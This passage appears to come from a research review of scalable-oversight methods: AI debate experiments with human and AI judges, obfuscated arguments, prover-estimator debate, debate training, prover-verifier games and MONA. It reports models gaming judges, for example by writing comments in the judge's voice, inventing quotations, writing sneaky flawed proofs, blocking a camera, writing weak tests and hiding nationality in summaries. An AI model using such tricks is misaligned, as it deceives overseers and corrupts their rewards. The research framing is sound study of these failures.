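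The opposing arguments did help when the AI's first answer was wrong. This fits the exam study's results for two-sided explanations, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that such questioning would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

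In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked under much better conditions. For each of 48 questions, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They earned at least $17.50 per question. They answered about 74% of the questions correctly, again no better than the AI. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, which did not help.

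Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, but two others scored below 60%. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answer first may prevent good researchers from finding its faults.

In debate experiments, researchers usually assign the sides, so judges get no hint of the model's own view. Real evaluators often know or can guess which answer the model prefers. For example, someone assessing whether a model is safe can assume the model will say it is. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model that picks its own side and explains its choice.

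### When a debater uses rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether wording alone could decide a debate. AI models argued about detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both sides had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The judges had not read the stories.

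The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices:

- Anchoring relies on people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first.
- Fallacies included straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon made the argument sound expert without adding any substance.
- Verbosity made the argument longer and added a supporting reason.

The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The results do not show whether some devices work better than others.

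The researchers also had six AI models judge each rewritten version, and included it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed away from it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of these devices when a writer uses them without such a filter. But training on debate outcomes would also select for wording that wins, over many more rounds, so the filtered debates may better represent what a trained debater would produce.

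Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but their design can't separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. They used only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two in which it spoke first may just have been easier.

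Together, those figures give an overall accuracy of around 52%, so the truth had almost no advantage in these debates. One reason may be that the researchers had picked the most tempting innocent suspect.

These results do not contradict the gains in the other experiments, because a debate can improve people's judgement and still leave it open to manipulation. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured how much people improved after hearing a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared different versions of the same debate. Whether right answers keep their advantage depends on the size of both effects. If right answers win 70% of debates and rhetoric lowers that by 8.6 points, they still win 61%. If they win 59%, as in the pooled results from Carro and colleagues, the same rhetoric lowers that to about 50%, and being right is no longer rewarded.

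An honest debater could use the same devices, and the study gives no evidence that they work better for the wrong side. If both sides write at length and in jargon, the effects might cancel out. But fallacies seem more useful to someone with a bad case, and in this study the opposing side could not point them out, because the researchers left its text unchanged.

Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about other things, such as motive. Training judges to look for rhetoric or for physical evidence would be easy to test, but neither comparison shows that it would help, since the people who did so may have been better judges anyway.

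### Juries and panels

Several judges might cancel out one another's mistakes. If three people are each right with probability *p* and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For *p* = 0.61, this is 66%. Carro and colleagues got similar results when they grouped individual verdicts. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. The participants didn't vote as a group, but this doesn't matter much if the aim is to combine independent labels.

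Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person instead discussed the question with two AI models, one on each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. The researchers instructed some models to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others a mistaken one, then let them discuss a debate they had read. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

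This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. With seven judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. These panels also differed in the personalities the researchers had assigned, so the mix of models may not fully explain the reversal. The result may only reflect how firmly the models followed their instructions, so it does not show that wrong positions persuade people better.

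Results were also mixed for AI judges without assigned beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already.

### Errors that neither side can find

Even a judge who resists rhetoric needs an opposing debater who can find the flaw in a bad argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments from around 2020 in which people played both the debaters and the judge, often on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later. To prevent this, the researchers proposed letting the opponent question a saved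 copy of an AI debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

Researchers studying debate found no rule that stops what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that contain only a few errors, and neither debater knows where the errors are. Both know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater only needs to show that no number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051. They split this into two claims, one about 2 to 45 and one about 46 to 89. The opponent knows that 83 is a factor and challenges the second claim. The debater splits that range again, and after a few rounds the judge divides 8,051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and sees that the claim was false.

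The same argument is much harder to refute for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters know that the claim is false. But at each split the opponent must say which half contains a factor. Reaching a factor would take about a thousand correct choices, and an opponent who could make them could factor the number. A judge who checked a single candidate at random would have roughly a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of finding the error.

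In this case, the judge can check many steps, correctly find them all true, and still endorse a false conclusion. This can happen even if the judge has none of the weaknesses that psychologists have found in human readers.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would win a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the primality test is far easier than finding a factor, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Their physics arguments had no such obvious weakness. They built these by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. After enough of these choices, a debater defending a wrong answer can assume several false but useful claims without knowing which ones are false.

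Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In two of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 60 claims to hold and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the argument has only a 55% chance of holding. A judge therefore can't reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting sound ones like these. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them.

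### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to stop asking the opponent to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the opponent only has to say how likely each claim is. The paper calls the system that makes the argument the prover, or Alice, and its opponent the estimator, or Bob. In simplified form, a debate runs as follows:

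1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns more the closer his estimate is to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
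4. A program works out what these new estimates imply about the larger claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a smaller claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim, with higher stakes each time.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between Bob's estimate and the person's verdict.

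Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows from the quick test that the number has a factor between 1 and its square root, and for simplicity, suppose it has only one. He can't tell which range it is in, so he gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. His estimates are therefore consistent with his original position that the number isn't prime.

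Alice has to pick a range and bet that Bob's 90% is too low or too high. She doesn't know where the factor is either. If she bets that it is too low and a person could check the range directly, her average gain would be

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice also gains nothing on average by betting that it is too high. She can't gain from an error she can't find, so hiding the error from both herself and Bob no longer helps her.

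Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim. She says his estimate is too low. If he then gives reasonable estimates for the smaller claims, they contradict his earlier figure and she gains. If he keeps denying true claims, the debate eventually reaches one that a person can check, and she gains then. The stakes rise quickly enough for this gain to outweigh all her earlier losses.

The formal guarantee depends on a number ρ, which measures how fragile an argument is. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. In a proof that fails if any step is wrong, ρ equals the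 number of steps.

For an argument broken down *d* times, an honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice might use, there is also a strategy for Bob, needing a limited amount of extra computation, that holds her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. The best Alice can do is therefore to answer correctly almost all the time.

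As a result, the protocol also rejects some sound arguments. If the huge number is prime, Alice's argument from ten ranges is correct but fragile, because Bob can still put a small doubt on each range and a large doubt on the conclusion, as he did when she was lying. She has to find a sturdier argument, and for some true claims she may not know how to make one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof checker and reserving this kind of debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

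The guarantee also has practical limits. Bob's extra computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so the ten ranges in the example would require far more computation. The rewards can also be tiny. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, or about a million if Bob instead challenged one of four claims at random in each round.

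The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing one needs access to the true answers, so training would have to find that strategy some other way. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of fragility caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

The guarantee also depends on the person in step 6, whose verdict the proof treats as the truth. That person has a much easier job than the judges in the experiments with people, because the claim is small and the debate has already removed most of the argument around it. But if people tend to misjudge certain small claims in the same way, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims and collect the reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors as an open problem.

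## Can a training method keep approval tied to correctness?

Several training methods make it harder for a model to win approval with wrong answers, but none makes it impossible. Training a critic alongside the model kept an AI judge reliable for longer. Training a model to convince a small checker made its solutions easier for hurried people to check, but also made the model less accurate. A method called MONA approves actions one at a time and ignores how they turn out, so training gives the model no incentive to follow plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In most of these experiments an AI model did the approving, so the results are weaker evidence about human approval.

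### A critic that trains with the model

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments only tested whether it helps a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. Its debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF except that an AI model supplies the judgements. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used competition mathematics problems with known answers. A training round works as follows:

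1. The model plays Alice, who thinks privately about a problem and then writes a solution.
2. The same model plays Bob, who reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
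5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model being trained, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which an older model supervises a newer, more capable one.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
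|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers (verifiable reward) | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on the known answers, but the gain is only two points. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak. That estimate is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

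The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed level, whereas without one it fell while the reward kept rising, as in the best-of-n example with convincing errors. Developers without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a judge that does better than chance, it equals

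$$\sqrt{(H - F)(P - M)}$$

*H* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *P* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *M* is the share of rejected answers that are right. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0. The reader who accepted 96 of 120 right chains and 32 of 80 wrong ones would score 0.41. The judge's score fell steadily when the judge worked alone, but stayed stable for much longer when the judge also read a critique.

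Slower training may explain part of this. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't rule this out. But Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up after that, so slow learning is probably not the whole explanation.

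### How the model fooled a judge working alone

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not taking part. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

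These tricks spread easily because a comment that sways the judge may work on nearly any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. This may be why rewards from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards based on known answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that a few problems on which the judge can be fooled could have an outsized effect on the model.

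Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, much as people usually are in RLHF, Alice learned to exploit it faster, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Having Alice write short numbered steps should have made errors easier to find, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### When the critic fools the judge

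Bob can win by finding Alice's mistakes or by misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, and they expect critics to fool the judge unless something restrains them. The cap also prevents Bob from fully explaining some subtle errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

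Even with the cap, Bob was not honest. Under his usual instructions, he was to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge counted as a failure of his role. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He behaved the same way when instructed to argue against her. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

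In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this dishonesty. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's job is to challenge that answer, like a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for a client whether or not the client is guilty. But the post also says that Bob wrote in capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which the researchers had not hoped for.

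This defence works only if false objections do not take too much reward away from right answers. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to win with false objections and the judge got worse during training, but the first player's answers still became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems in that experiment were easy for its models, so the researchers had to limit how long the models could reason. Both experiments show that a critic will exploit the judge if it can, but this did more damage in one than in the other.

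Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool it very quickly. Adding a critique made the rewards more accurate, and adding a rebuttal from Alice improved them further. Training with both produced a model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and one critique. But the arguments became less honest as the debate grew longer. Bob invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the problem, and she replied with accusations and capital letters.

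The researchers also trained a critic using the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic that can identify a wrong answer may therefore still fail to convince the judge.

It isn't clear that the critic needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that used best-of-n to imitate training. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. But in their own early runs, untrained critics did no better than no critic. Following the theory more closely may not settle the design either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate with rewards carefully matched to the theory, but still describe misaligned incentives.

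Finally, these results concern correct answers rather than valid steps. The judge's instructions were to rule on Alice's final answer, so she could win with faulty reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer. This also makes the judge's task harder, because if Bob finds a bad step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is wrong.

### What makes a critique useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique improves a judge's verdicts. They did not train any model on those verdicts. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy critiqued the answer, saying whether it agreed and why. For comparison, the judge also heard the first copy alone.

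The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Strong model and judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
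| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rejected about as many right answers as before, so it got better at telling the two apart. However, the first figure in the table falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

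Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, where the judges tended to summarise the critique. With only five pairs, the effect of these conditions is hard to separate from that of general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account of the project that adds mathematics problems, says instead that the judge must be above a certain level of capability.

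Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Reading the later rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second adviser who argued for its own answer was no substitute for a critic. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling existing answers, although Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they trained against a weakened judge.

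### Would a person make the same mistakes?

All the judges in these two studies were AI models, and some of the tricks would probably fail on people. Few readers would accept a wrong solution just because it contains a comment saying the judge is convinced. People can also change their standards once they notice a trick, whereas the judge in the training experiment stayed fixed.

But people have their own weaknesses, and training would reward answers that exploit those instead. Persuasive rewriting moved human verdicts by 8.6 points in the debates about detective stories. Critiques help only judges who check them, and most people who received links from the fictional AI Theta never opened one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong. The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes the judge performs every check perfectly.

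Elasky and colleagues describe older work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The models also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. These studies suggest that critiques can help people, but they do not show that critiques would still help if models were rewarded in training for persuading people.

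Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan for an AI judge, rather than people, to reward individual outputs, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which is too much for anyone to read during training. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Auditors would then have to notice when a judge had started to fail, which Kenton and colleagues could do because they had the answers to every problem.

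### Solutions written to be checked

A critic gives the judge more information but leaves Alice to write her solution however she likes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the solution itself more legible, meaning that a reader can more easily check its reasoning and find its errors.

The researchers, then at OpenAI, first trained a model only on whether it got the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to solve each problem in several ways. The solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding only verifiably correct answers can therefore produce solutions that people can no longer check.

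The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover tries to write solutions that the verifier accepts, aiming for correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, with scores *V*₁ and *V*₂, the main part of its loss is

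$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

Training reduces this loss. If the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A smaller term keeps the scores close to zero. RLHF uses the same formula for preferences, but here known answers decide which solution counts as better, so a fluent wrong solution can't win the comparison just by being liked.

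The researchers then train the prover against the new verifier. A solution with an above-average score gets a reward if it fits the prover's role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and an equal penalty if it doesn't. Solutions with below-average scores get a fixed penalty. The next verifier is trained on the new solutions as well as earlier ones, so its training data includes the incorrect solutions that its predecessor scored highly.

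Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes and statements that did not follow, while its later ones were mostly sound, with a small flaw. One later solution translated a sentence in the problem into the wrong equation. The helpful prover got more answers right.

People with limited time became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they checked these solutions about as well as they had checked the original model's, although the prover was now much better at mathematics. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

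The two trends might not mean that people became better judges. Most of the helpful prover's solutions were right and most of the sneaky prover's were wrong. If both provers' solutions had become more convincing, people would have accepted more of each, and their accuracy would have risen for the helpful prover and fallen for the sneaky one. To show that people got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, one would have to compare how often they accepted the helpful prover's right solutions with how often they accepted its wrong ones. The helpful prover's mistakes also matter most in practice, because developers would release only that prover.

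The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and the verifier did not become harder to fool when it had used as much compute as the prover. Nobody knows where a human reader would fall on this scale, or how that would change as models improve. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, so for open-ended tasks developers would have to hope that habits learned in mathematics carry over.

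### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get answers right. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

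| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The last row probably makes the improvement look too large, because the model trained for both jobs reached only two fifths of the solver's accuracy, compared with three quarters in the earlier study. Kim and Lee also suggest that the tax may have arisen partly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. If so, models that think privately before they answer may already avoid some of it.

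Separating the solver from the translator raises new problems for the reader. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on nearly all of those the translator wrote an explanation for the wrong answer. The explanation also doesn't record how the solver reached its answer, so readers can learn little about faithfulness from a sound one. In the exam study, explanations that another model wrote afterwards to support an answer led people to accept more wrong answers. Training against a verifier is meant to prevent this, but Kim and Lee did not test their explanations on people.

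In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a method that prompts a model, rather than training it, to write short, self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier steps it relies on. Eighty people each checked four solutions to grade-school problems, two right and two wrong, in either this format or ordinary prose.

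| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People found the new format easier and more useful but were no better at judging the solutions. The six-point drop in their accuracy could be due to chance. The last row is based on the group sizes that Schröppel gives for another measure. It suggests that the format may have made errors harder to notice, although that difference is also not quite statistically reliable.

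Length could be one reason the new format didn't help. It made the model's output about three times as long, since each step had to repeat its context. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models in *When the Chain Breaks*, and many said that long chains were repetitive and hard to follow. If developers rewarded reasoning that readers describe as easy to check, they might get chains like Schröppel's, which people liked more without finding more of the mistakes. It would be safer to plant errors in the reasoning and reward formats in which people find them.

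### Approving actions without rewarding their results

The methods so far try to improve the judge or the text that the judge reads. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead limits what a model can gain by exploiting a judge's mistakes. The method applies to AI agents, which take a series of actions, and it provides the strongest argument for human endorsement as a training target.

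Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. When an agent takes action *i* of *T*, training favours whatever increases

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

(often with later rewards counting for less). MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval score:

$$r_i + A_i$$

Here *A*ᵢ is the overseer's estimate, at the time, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

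One of the study's experiments is a game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera to block its view and then put both boxes in the hole. A 10-move intended route would earn 0.90 points and a 30-move trick would earn 1.70, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve it.

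In a second experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. An AI rater scores each test for correctness but doesn't check whether the tests cover the whole problem. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, the model could test only 2, 3, 5 and 7, all with the answer "yes", and then write a program that always says "yes". Ordinary training led the model to write weak tests like these. MONA used the same rewards, but the program's success in the second stage no longer reinforced writing easy tests. Programs written by the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests than those from ordinary training, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

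The third experiment is the closest to approving written reasoning. A model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but stressed how little money an English teacher with identical figures had left after expenses. Someone reading one of these summaries would have found little to object to. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

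(The penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the hiding. When the researchers accidentally reversed it, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, the model still hid it.)

These results also show why approving each step is not enough. All three experiments rewarded individual steps, as process supervision does, but ordinary training still produced the tricks because early steps also earned credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple model of these incentives, that an agent has a reason to influence all later situations and rewards under ordinary reinforcement learning, but no reason to influence any of them under MONA.

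The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model used it to make the right decision. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. Step labels from sampled continuations have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out. Asking people to predict the result can also fail, because forecasters might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a good score and so cause the overseer to approve the summary.

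MONA gives a reason to prefer human endorsement even when results are easy to measure, if a model could raise the measured result in ways nobody would want. Under this argument, the overseer's limited understanding is useful because it limits what the model can learn to do.

MONA does not stop an overseer from approving a single action that looks good but isn't, such as a flattering answer or a program that just lists the expected outputs. The same proof implies that the agent still has a reason to influence the approval of its current action, for example by persuading the overseer that it will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides can make this problem worse. A reasoning chain that a reader approves as a whole counts as one action, so MONA offers no protection against a convincing error inside it, and approving smaller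 steps helps only if readers can judge them accurately.

MONA can also keep a system from learning good ideas that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

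The approval in these experiments came from an AI rater or a formula, not from people. In the box game, the formula was based on a strategy already known to be good. The agent coped with some noise in that formula, but random noise is easier to tolerate than a mistake that people make consistently.

One remedy for such mistakes conflicts with MONA. The RLHS project, which trained the shop assistants described earlier, proposes showing people the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. A customer who learns that the phone lacks 5G will no longer reward the assistant for claiming otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on results brings back the incentive for schemes that span many actions, and they would rather improve the judgement of single actions through other methods, such as debate. Their argument is stronger for agents that take many actions than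 for an assistant giving a customer a single answer, where there may be no such scheme to worry about.

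## What can check reasoning without relying on whether it convinces?

A program that compares answers, runs tests or checks a formal proof gives the same result however persuasive the writing is. A person still has to supply the answer key, choose the tests or confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Arguments in ordinary prose are harder to check. AI graders do much better when they have a worked solution or marking scheme. Audits can correct the bias in people's approval if someone repeats them as the model changes. People can also check small, randomly chosen parts of an argument, but this works well only when a single mistake would show up in many of the possible checks.

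### Answer keys and test suites

Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes the least judgement. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 800 answers to olympiad problems this way. It accepted one of the 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of the 525 right ones, so this check would rarely have rewarded a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

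An answer key can be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to be hard for AI, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. Training on that key would penalize a model for answering those questions correctly.

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes. If a bug affected 2% of possible inputs, 35 randomly chosen tests would miss it about half the time. Good testers catch more bugs by picking awkward inputs. But Iyengar found that a capable model's wrong programs often pass basic tests, and training that rewards passing those tests would reward these programs too.

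### Right answers from bad reasoning

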